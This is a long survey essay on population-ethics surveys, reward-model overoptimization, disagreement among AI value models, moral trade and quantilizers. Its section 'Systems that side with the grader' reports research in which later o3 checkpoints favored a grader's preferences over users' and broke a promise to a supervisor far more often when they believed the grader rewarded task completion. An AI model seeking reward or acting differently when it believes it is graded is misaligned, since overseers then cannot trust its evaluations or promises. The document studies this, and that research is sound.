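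Spears (2020), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, reached a similar conclusion with a more familiar case. Participants read about a couple with two children deciding whether to have another, and judged which facts about the future child should count morally. Nearly three-quarters thought it mattered both whether the child would have a very happy life and whether the child would suffer. Caviola and colleagues report that only 15% endorsed the strict Asymmetry, which counts the suffering but not the happiness. People who did better on tests of cognitive reflection, such as simple but misleading arithmetic problems, were more likely to think that a good life mattered.

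Aaron (2023) replied that confounding factors make the study invalid as a test of the Asymmetry. Such factors are possible in the story, because the couple's family is already happy and a joyful child might make the parents and siblings happier still. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people would then have a reason to favor having the child. Caviola and colleagues' neutral world mostly avoids this problem, although Bruers had only weak confidence in their result too. He expected answers to depend on which other populations people could choose, and thought people might accept the Asymmetry more readily when it helped them avoid the repugnant conclusion.

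### Larger populations or happier ones

Even people who think it is good to add one happy person may not want to keep adding more. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilizations that would each last for millions of years, one ten times larger than the other. Either everyone in both civilizations was happy or everyone was unhappy. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilization and 7 means a strong preference for the larger one. The spread is the standard deviation.

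| Choice | Happy: average | Happy: spread | Unhappy: average | Unhappy: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 1.84 | 3.04 | 1.99 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 1.93 | 2.56 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 1.99 | 2.32 | 1.49 |

On average, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million, about one five-thousandth of the world's current population. Caviola and colleagues had told them that overpopulation and shortages would not be a problem and that several Earth-like planets were available, but some still mentioned crowding in their comments. The instructions also did not say whether other people existed elsewhere, so participants who chose a small civilization may not have been imagining a nearly empty universe.

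The spread of answers is more informative than the average. If answers were scattered evenly over all seven options, their standard deviation would be 2. For one or ten billion happy people it was 1.99, so participants had almost no shared view. As populations grew, participants agreed slightly less about creating happiness and more about avoiding misery. The increased agreement about misery is partly an effect of the seven-point scale, but the average answer also moved steadily towards preferring the smaller unhappy civilization.

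The Center for Reducing Suffering, which advocates prioritizing the prevention of suffering, expects this pattern to hold or strengthen for populations in the trillions and quadrillions. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has asked people about populations that large. They may treat "a trillion" much like "ten billion", showing the same scope insensitivity as in the study of drowning birds.

#### The pull of the average

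People also care about how happy each person is. Participants clearly preferred a civilization of 4,000 people at +60 happiness to one of 6,000 at +40, although total happiness was the same in both. They may not have noticed that the totals were equal. Only 47% said they were equal when asked directly, which the anonymous evaluator took as a sign that people struggled with the mathematics. But the preference remained when Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who had made a mistake.

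To weigh average against total happiness, researchers asked participants to compare 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 with larger, less happy populations. Participants favoured 100,000 people at +90 over the thousand, and were about evenly divided when the 100,000 were at +70. They preferred the thousand to 100,000 people at +50, and even to a billion at +50, a population with half a million times as much total happiness. Choosing the thousand over the billion loses more than 99.999% of the available value if only the total matters, while choosing the billion loses half if only the average matters.

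Half the participants were told to follow their gut reaction, and the other half to think long and hard. Reflection moved answers towards the larger total. For the billion happy people, the average rose from 2.91 to 3.55 on a scale where 4 means that both civilizations are equally good. But reflection didn't bring people closer together. In eight of the ten comparisons, including those about unhappy populations, answers varied more among those who reflected. Averages nearer the middle leave more room for variation, which may partly explain this, and a minute's thought is weak evidence of what people might conclude after years. Still, these are among the few data on whether reflection makes people agree about extreme cases.

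The last experiment tested the seemingly harmless first step of the mere addition paradox. Participants compared a world of 1,000 people at +100 with a world containing the same people plus another 1,000 at a lower but still positive level. The two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. When the added people were at +10, participants tended to prefer the world without them, so many people would reject Parfit's argument at its first step.

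Because of the same attraction to high averages, participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first thousand. The extra people raise the average, but their lives are close to the worst imaginable. When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who suffer less than the current average, participants said it was bad. More than a third of those who judged unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way. An agent that optimized for their choices between worlds would add these unhappy people, even though they judged doing so to be bad in general.

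The anonymous evaluator wondered whether such answers are moral intuitions or just what people produce when forced into a utilitarian framework. The answers shift in sensible directions as the numbers change, so they aren't random. But people who give opposite answers to two versions of the same question haven't settled what they want, and fewer than 2% chose the option of saying that they didn't know or that the question made no sense.

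### Futures people say they want

The physicist Tegmark (2017) asked people more directly what a future civilization should strive for, in a survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. The survey also covered whether life should spread into the cosmos, who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and which of twelve scenarios from the book people preferred. *Superintelligence survey* reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the most popular aim was "minimizing suffering", which roughly a third of respondents ranked highest.

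If no aim was the first choice of more than a third of respondents, two respondents picked at random would share a first choice at most about a third of the time. That figure applies only to people who chose to take a survey promoted with a book about advanced AI, on the website of an institute concerned with AI's dangers. They may have been unusually interested in technology or worried about it. "Minimizing suffering" also covers very different plans, from a happy civilization with little pain to an empty universe.

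*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (2023) reports that most participants in samples from Australia, China, Britain and the United States favoured one of four utopias: Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist or Religious. All four appeared across the countries, but in different proportions. The researchers saw this as possible common ground between cultures, and it suggests that a Chinese Futurist and an American Futurist could talk easily. It also means that the deepest disagreements may lie within countries, since Futurists and Primitivists who live near each other want things that are hard to build in the same place.

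More recent evidence is scarce. Reinstein looked for follow-ups to Caviola and colleagues' experiments and found none. Pollsters have since tended to ask about the control of AI rather than the world it should help create. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), for example, reports a public preference for strong, independent oversight, which is compatible with almost any idea of a good future.

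### If most people want moderation

If most people really would stop at about three-quarters of the maximum, they would reject a world devoted entirely to any one good, even one they value highly. Few would support a world filled with rats on heroin or endless hymns. Agents designed to optimize less hard might suit such people better, but they would still need a goal, and a Futurist and a Primitivist could both reject the world of rats on heroin without agreeing on anything else.

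Moderation could make other people's ideals easier to live with. Suppose A is perfectly satisfied when freedom stands at 80 out of 100, gets nothing from a life with no freedom, and loses satisfaction in proportion to the square of the distance from 80. If B sets freedom at 74, A loses about half a percent of the possible satisfaction, and if B sets it at 60, about 6%. Small disagreements therefore reduce A's satisfaction very little. The same reasoning doesn't apply to two people who each want as much as possible of different goods, because neither has an ideal level to stay near. The squared relationship is an assumption, however, because Hornsey and colleagues asked where people's ideals lie, not how much worse it would be to miss them.

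In many cases, people wouldn't need to share an ideal. A powerful enough agent could let one person die at 90 and another live forever, and give each as much sadness as they wanted. But everyone in a universe has to share the same population size, so someone who thinks 1.5 million happy people is ideal and someone who wants trillions can't both get what they want.

Wanting individual lives to be moderately happy also doesn't imply wanting a moderate number of them. An agent could give everyone exactly 75% of the maximum happiness and then fill every reachable galaxy with such people. The surveys don't show whether those who chose 75 for themselves would be pleased with that outcome. *The long-term future*, an online survey of attitudes, found that participants were keener on humanity spreading to other solar systems than on a population of ten billion instead of one billion. Perhaps they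 wanted more room for roughly the same number of people. An agent that learned only that they wanted humanity to spread could easily create a larger population than they wanted.

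## What happens when AI systems are optimized against human judgments

Survey researchers can only ask people to imagine an optimized world. In AI training, engineers build a stand-in for human judgment, optimize against it and measure the result.

Engineers start by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that differences between its scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer x to answer y is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Finally, they optimize a language model, the program that writes the answers, for high scores. The simplest method, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that scores highest.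 Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized language models for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

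The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula d(a − bd), where a and b are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original ones. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under this formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality began to fall only after more optimization.

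If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising, as B's score does when two people's value scales are normal. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimization leads to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimized system will give needlessly long answers. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still mislead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimization concentrates on the answers that the model overrates.

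These experiments used the now very old GPT-3 family of models, but later work found the same pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

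Training a reward model on more data improves the results of optimizing against it, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that optimizing against each one could reach. The gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. Theory predicts this curve when someone uses a limited number of comparisons to choose among options whose values are normally distributed. The fit suggests that gold scores have light tails, at least for chatbot answers, but it doesn't show how heavy the tails of the errors are.

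A study of story writing bears more directly on whether agreement in ordinary cases predicts what happens under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to read two stories and pick the better one. Their reference judge, a large model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges were trained to imitate the reference. Some reasoned in writing before deciding, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often about stories written by people. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, judged by the highest rating each writer received from the reference.

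With mid-sized judges, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. If these ratings follow the usual chess scale, the reference would pick a story by that writer's final version over one by its peak version only about 15% of the time. So the reasoning judge, which agreed more with the reference about ordinary stories, was the worse guide to the reference's ratings after optimization. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods. A smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

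### Reward models that learned from the same examples

Alexander's Mr. Red and Ms. Green learned the word "happiness" from the same examples but came to mean slightly different things by it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in 25 reward models, which were almost equally accurate on familiar kinds of text but diverged on unfamiliar text. When two models whose earliest training had started from different random settings each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The disagreement tended to grow during optimization, because each optimized system became closely tuned to its own reward model.

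Picking different winners doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, since two people whose scores are normally distributed and strongly correlated also seldom share a favourite. The 25 models also differ by chance, and nobody intended them to have different values. Still, they are the closest thing to an experiment on Alexander's story, because models with much the same training agreed about familiar cases and disagreed about unfamiliar ones.

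In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined the extremes of such scales. They had each of ten reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or more, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Even models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently. The models also tended to give low scores to words for groups such as "Jews" and "Black people", which Christian and colleagues suspect is a side effect of training against harmful text. If such words often appear in abuse, a model can learn to penalize the words rather than the abuse, and nobody may notice until a system is optimized for that model's scores.

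### Pooling people who disagree

Real training data comes from many people who want different things, but the usual method fits a single score to all of them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how far optimizing that score can leave average welfare below the best achievable level. They define distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare a method achieves, so a distortion of two means that average welfare is half of what it could have been.

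In their model, each person's welfare from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose the better answer more reliably when it raises their welfare by more. The parameter β sets how reliable these choices are. At β = 5, a person picks the better answer 99% of the time if it raises their welfare by 1, and 62% of the time if it raises their welfare by 0.1.

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot that can explain things in plain text or in diagrams. Nineteen of them are blind and get nothing from diagrams. The other 81 slightly prefer diagrams.

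| | Welfare from plain text | Welfare from diagrams | Chance of choosing plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 blind users | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 81 sighted users | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Average of all 100 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 49% |

Plain text narrowly loses, so the pooled score is higher for diagrams, and a fully optimized chatbot always uses them. Average welfare is then 0.081, whereas always using plain text would have given 0.19, a distortion of about 2.3. Even choosing between the two at random would have averaged about 0.14. Asking more people for one comparison each wouldn't help, because a nearly even split could also mean that everyone is close to indifferent.

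Gölz and colleagues' main bound generalizes this example. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or about 2.5 at β = 5, however many people take part. The limit grows with β because a very reliable chooser picks the better answer almost every time, whether it is slightly or far better, so the choices give less information about the size of the difference. The usual method can do worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most about β²/4 if nothing restricts the optimization.

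In practice, engineers usually keep the optimized system close to the original, and Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value only B. Almost every comparison includes C, which nearly always wins. The few who prefer B make it beat C slightly more often than A does, so B scores higher than A. If the system can't move far enough from its original behaviour to give answer C, it gives everyone B. At β = 10, average welfare is then about a five-hundredth of what A would have provided.

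That case requires very lopsided comparisons. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the loss can be when the comparisons come from the original system's typical answers. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always stays within the limit of about β/2. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in people's comparisons.

These bounds come from proofs rather than human data, and they assume that one person's welfare can be added to another's. But they apply to people who really want different things, and the losses remain even with unlimited data. The losses also don't depend on extreme options. In the chatbot example, optimization caused harm by turning a nearly even split into a rule that applied to everyone.

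*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of handling such disagreement in training. Keeping every person's rating reduced the system's toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating, and nearly six times as much as using only the cases on which everyone agreed. Requiring consensus probably left less data to learn from, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the cases on which everyone agreed seem to have been a poor guide to the rest.

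### Disagreement among AI systems

AI companies write model specifications, documents that list the principles their systems should follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, someone wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value.

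At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000, or nearly a quarter. These shares overstate everyday disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to force a conflict and rewrote many so that the user leaned strongly to one side. They also didn't include a matching set of ordinary requests, so their results don't measure how far agreement falls when values conflict.

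More than 26,000 scenarios produced strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models alone, although OpenAI trains its models to follow one published specification. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed the market. Three AI judges checked answers against the specification, and pairs of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Like Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, the specification lets people accept every principle in it without deciding which should take priority when two conflict.

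Other researchers have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models match human preferences more closely. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the models exaggerate those preferences, giving almost the same answer every time to dilemmas on which people's answers vary.

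A model that exaggerates a human preference can still appear to agree with people. Two randomly chosen human decisions about whether to spare the young or the old match only about 62% of the time. A model that always spared the young would match a random human decision about 75% of the time, which is more often than people match one another. Yet the quarter of decisions that favored the old would have no influence on its choices.

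Training may encourage this. Pooled ratings reward a decisive answer equally whether nearly everyone agrees or people are closely divided, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that stronger optimization concentrates a system's output on a few high-scoring answers, which amplifies majority views.

The models' answers also depend on the language of the question. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that how closely they matched human judgments varied considerably by language. People show a similar instability, since their answers to Footbridge changed when they read it in a foreign language.

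### Systems that side with the grader

Optimization can also change what a system pursues. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the system's work. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a system that tries to help them behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models favor the grader's preferences over users' by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy writes in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model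 is favoring the grader's preference over users'.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

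Another test examined honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
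|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Anyone who tested the two versions only when the models believed the grader rewarded honesty would have judged the later one more trustworthy. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker in some tests. It also concerns a conflict between instructions and scores, not between two moral views. The models loosely resemble people whose moral agreement depends on needing one another's approval, but the experiment can't show how common such people are.

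### Errors and differences in values

A reward model is a flawed copy of someone's judgment, and its makers would correct it if they could. Two people with different values may have no error to correct, since one could know everything about the other's values and still want a different world. The slow gains from extra data that Aouad and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about whether moral disagreements would shrink.

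The rise and fall of the gold score carries over better to two people. If the gold model stands for B and the smaller reward model for A, B benefits from A's optimization at first and later loses. But reward models can fail in ways that almost no human would, such as preferring an answer just because it is long. Two people probably share more of the common sense that rules out such mistakes. But they can disagree about something as basic as whether a blissful life without autonomy is worth living, and that difference may be larger than any error in a good reward model.

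The reference judge in most of the over-optimization experiments is also a program. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. The optimization is also mild. The best of 60,000 normally distributed options is only about 4.3 standard deviations above average, and here every option is text from the same language model. Quality fell even under this mild optimization, which is a reason for concern about stronger optimizers, but we can't use the curves to estimate how much of a galaxy's value B would lose.

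Gölz and colleagues' bounds and the exaggerated Moral Machine answers relate most directly to human disagreement, because the people involved favour different outcomes. The conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found are harder to interpret, since they could come from different priorities at the companies or from vague wording in their specifications.

A closer test would train two systems, each on a different group's ratings, optimize both increasingly hard, and have each group judge the other's system at every stage. These judgments would directly measure, at least for text, how much each group loses when a system is optimized for the other's ratings. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* describes a first step toward this test, a comparison of systems trained on ratings from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives.

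## Compromise and limits on optimization

Comparing systems trained for rival groups would show how much each group loses when the other gets everything it wants. Outside an experiment, people who disagree can divide things up or bargain, and both sides might then lose little.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, Paul's change of diet raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and each thinks the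 result is well worth a small sacrifice.

Ord calls this a moral trade, meaning a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It can work even when two people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out, so they would do better to send the money to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original plan as worth a net $500 to their cause. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

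Trust is the main obstacle to moral trade. Paul could eat meat in secret, though he and Victoria could guard against cheating by checking receipts or putting money in escrow. Victoria would find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway, and Paul may not know this himself. Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

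Real attempts to arrange compromises through trades have been small. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a swap could move a vote for Al Gore to a state where it might matter. In 2012, another site planned to match opposing political donations and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

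In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to remove many of these obstacles by enforcing contracts and searching for deals that suit everyone. This should help with broken promises, but even a perfect contract wouldn't show what Paul would have done without it.

### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which most people would regard a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way as nearly the best possible future, while a minority are total utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future close to its ideal, although the two ideals have little in common.

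The minority might get this deal even if the galaxies were initially divided equally among everyone. If 99% of people have common-sense views, they would start with about 19.8 billion of the 20 billion galaxies and have little use for nearly all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the minority to a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because the owners would rather have his money.

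This compromise depends on the majority having bounded values, which limited resources can nearly satisfy, and on neither group minding what the other builds. The believer in Alexander's essay, who would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable, might not be content with a pleasant Milky Way surrounded by billions of galaxies of it. A deal with him would have to restrict what the utilitarians do in their own galaxies, which might prevent them from getting most of what they want.

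Differences in taste can make trade worthwhile even when neither side's values are bounded. One group might want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups may also differ in how much they care about location, how soon they want resources and how much risk they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose that A values each of ten nearby galaxies at 3 and each of ten distant ones at 1, while B values all twenty at 1. If they split both kinds equally, A scores 20 and B scores 10. If A instead takes nine nearby galaxies and B takes the other eleven galaxies, A scores 27 and B scores 11.

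The same resources can sometimes serve both sides. Hedonists care only about bliss, and another group might care mainly about wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two could create a shared society of very blissful and wise beings, which they call a hybrid good. If a galaxy of such beings is worth 90% of a perfect galaxy on each side's scale, both sides get 90% of the value they could have had by controlling everything, compared with 50% from an even split. But if wisdom leaves little room in a mind for bliss, the hybrid could be worth less than half as much to the hedonists, who would then prefer to keep their own galaxies.

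### When bargaining fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that hybrid goods would help much if both sides have linear values, because each side's most efficient use of resources is probably very specific. A group with linear values and 1% of the galaxies might therefore get little more than 1% of what it wants. The initial division then matters a great deal. They roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences of the relevant kind, such people might make up one in a hundred of everyone with linear preferences. They warn that linear preferences could become much more common as people grow richer and reflect more.

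Similar values can make a bargain harder. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia can trade with either of them, but Annie and Bob have less to offer each other because they want the same resources and both believe nobody can worship two gods at once. Carlsmith's factions of utilitarians, each with its own recipe for perfect pleasure, would be in the same position. They might agree on nearly every survey question and still have no compromise better than dividing the galaxies between them.

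Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carry them out. If someone thinks suffering is a hundred times as bad as the same amount of happiness is good, they would think the suffering caused with 1% of all resources outweighs the happiness produced with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. They say they haven't studied the problem closely. There is little public work on it, partly because discussing threats could encourage them.

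If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for most moral views. Spreading power more widely doesn't guarantee these views protection, since a majority could ban something it finds slightly distasteful even if a minority values it above everything else. Victoria could trade with Paul because she had an income and he was free to change his diet, but someone with no resources and no rights has nothing to offer.

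### Abundance and the temptation to fight

In *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of much greater resources can reduce greed and conflict, even if each unit can still go to only one party. The title refers to Pareto improvements, changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off. In a 2018 talk, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, and argued that cooperating would be a safer way to benefit than fighting over them.

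Suppose two rivals each hold half of today's resources, new technology will multiply the total by a thousand, and each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to their satisfaction. If they share the gains equally, each gets about ten doublings. Seizing everything would give the winner only one more. If the loser of a fight keeps just what he has today, fighting makes sense only for someone who is more than 91% sure of winning.

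For someone with linear values, however, seizing everything is worth twice as much as sharing it, so a fight with even odds is about as attractive as peace, unless the fight destroys something.

Abundance could also make people's values more linear in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that as people get richer, they satisfy their easy desires and spend the rest on harder ones. Some of these may be selfish, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. Others may be competitive. If two rivals each want the larger monument, growth can't satisfy both.

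They suggest that the same bargaining procedure could therefore produce very different results at different times. People who still lack ordinary comforts may settle for getting them, but the same people might later insist on as many galaxies as possible. This favours making agreements before abundance arrives. Drexler's argument similarly requires people to understand in advance how much there will be to share, because only then will they see less reason to fight.

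### Living with people who still disagree

People may leave one another alone without any bargain. In an essay about being "nicer than Clippy", a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society would allow this, as it allows stamp collecting. Carlsmith calls preferences about what others do with things that are properly theirs "meddling preferences". Many moral theories imply such preferences, because they evaluate the whole world, including everyone's backyard.

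Carlsmith doesn't think such boundaries are absolute. Nobody may torture a child at home, and he expects similar limits to apply to anyone who can create suffering digital minds on a personal computer. A similar rule for galaxies would let people intervene against cruelty in a neighbour's galaxy but not against waste. Many people could probably accept that rule, but a total utilitarian would have to let a neighbour fill billions of planets with paperclips when those planets could have held happy lives.

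He also wants people to give others' preferences some weight for their own sake, which could make them willing to help a neighbour whose aims seem pointless. He rejects the extreme of counting every preference equally, partly because that would include the preferences of sadists. Helping also takes knowledge, and a well-meaning agent could still fail someone by misunderstanding what they want or by letting its own tastes influence what it gives them.

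If no such concern exists, a future with many powerful agents isn't obviously better than a future with one. Carlsmith considers someone whose exact values none of the agents share. If one agent fills its galaxies with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the variety doesn't help a person who wants none of them. Many people feel that agents who have to deal with one another would produce something healthier, but Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for this.

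One reader answered with the example of an entirely selfish person. The rest of humanity has different values and is far more powerful, yet it usually lets him keep his home and a small share of the world's wealth. The example is a good reason to think a weak party can do well under laws that protect it. It doesn't quite answer Carlsmith, who asked about a person whose values have no share of the power.

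Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, centre their approach on laws and customs. They question what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They argue that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, so they treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together.

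Leibo and colleagues argue that societies depend more on shared practices than on shared values. Traffic laws, for example, let strangers with different destinations use the same roads. The losing party in a court case may obey the ruling out of respect for the process, fear of punishment or habit. The quilt in their paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing different pieces together. They want AI to fit into this patchwork, with communities adapting the systems they use and several overlapping authorities setting limits.

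This describes ordinary politics well. It is harder to apply to an agent with overwhelming power, because a court can settle a dispute only if neither party can ignore its ruling. Leibo and colleagues recognize this danger and want institutions to stop any person, AI system or alliance from becoming that powerful. Because an AI system might manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, they also call for decentralized feedback that grows stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it. Their approach therefore mainly keeps disagreements from reaching the extreme case, and it offers much less help if one agent has already gained control.

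### Choosing from the best tenth

Another way to limit the damage is to optimize less. In 2015, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), a summary from the institute where she worked, explains the method.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a careful human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by its own value scale, keeps the top fraction q (the best tenth if q is 0.1), and draws one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

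This limits any harm that the value scale leaves out. Discarding the other actions makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so as long as harm is never negative, the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The limit is ten times when q is 0.1 and a hundred times when q is 0.01.

Suppose an experienced official would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. One has a hidden flaw that would cause 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage from the official's choice is 1 unit. Suppose the agent's scores for the plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the worst case, the flawed plan has the highest score.

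| Method | Average score | Chance of choosing the flawed plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose as the official would | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Draw from the best 10% | 1.76 | 1% | 10 |
| Draw from the best 1% | 2.67 | 10% | 100 |
| Take the best plan | 3.24 | 100% | 1,000 |

Drawing from the best tenth achieves more than half of the possible improvement in score with a hundredth of the maximizer's expected damage. If the agent acts for A and the damage falls on B, the limit protects B even though nobody has told the agent what B values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb against selecting too small a fraction of options has a similar purpose, but it requires an estimate of the correlation between the two scales, while the quantilizer requires a distribution whose expected damage B can accept.

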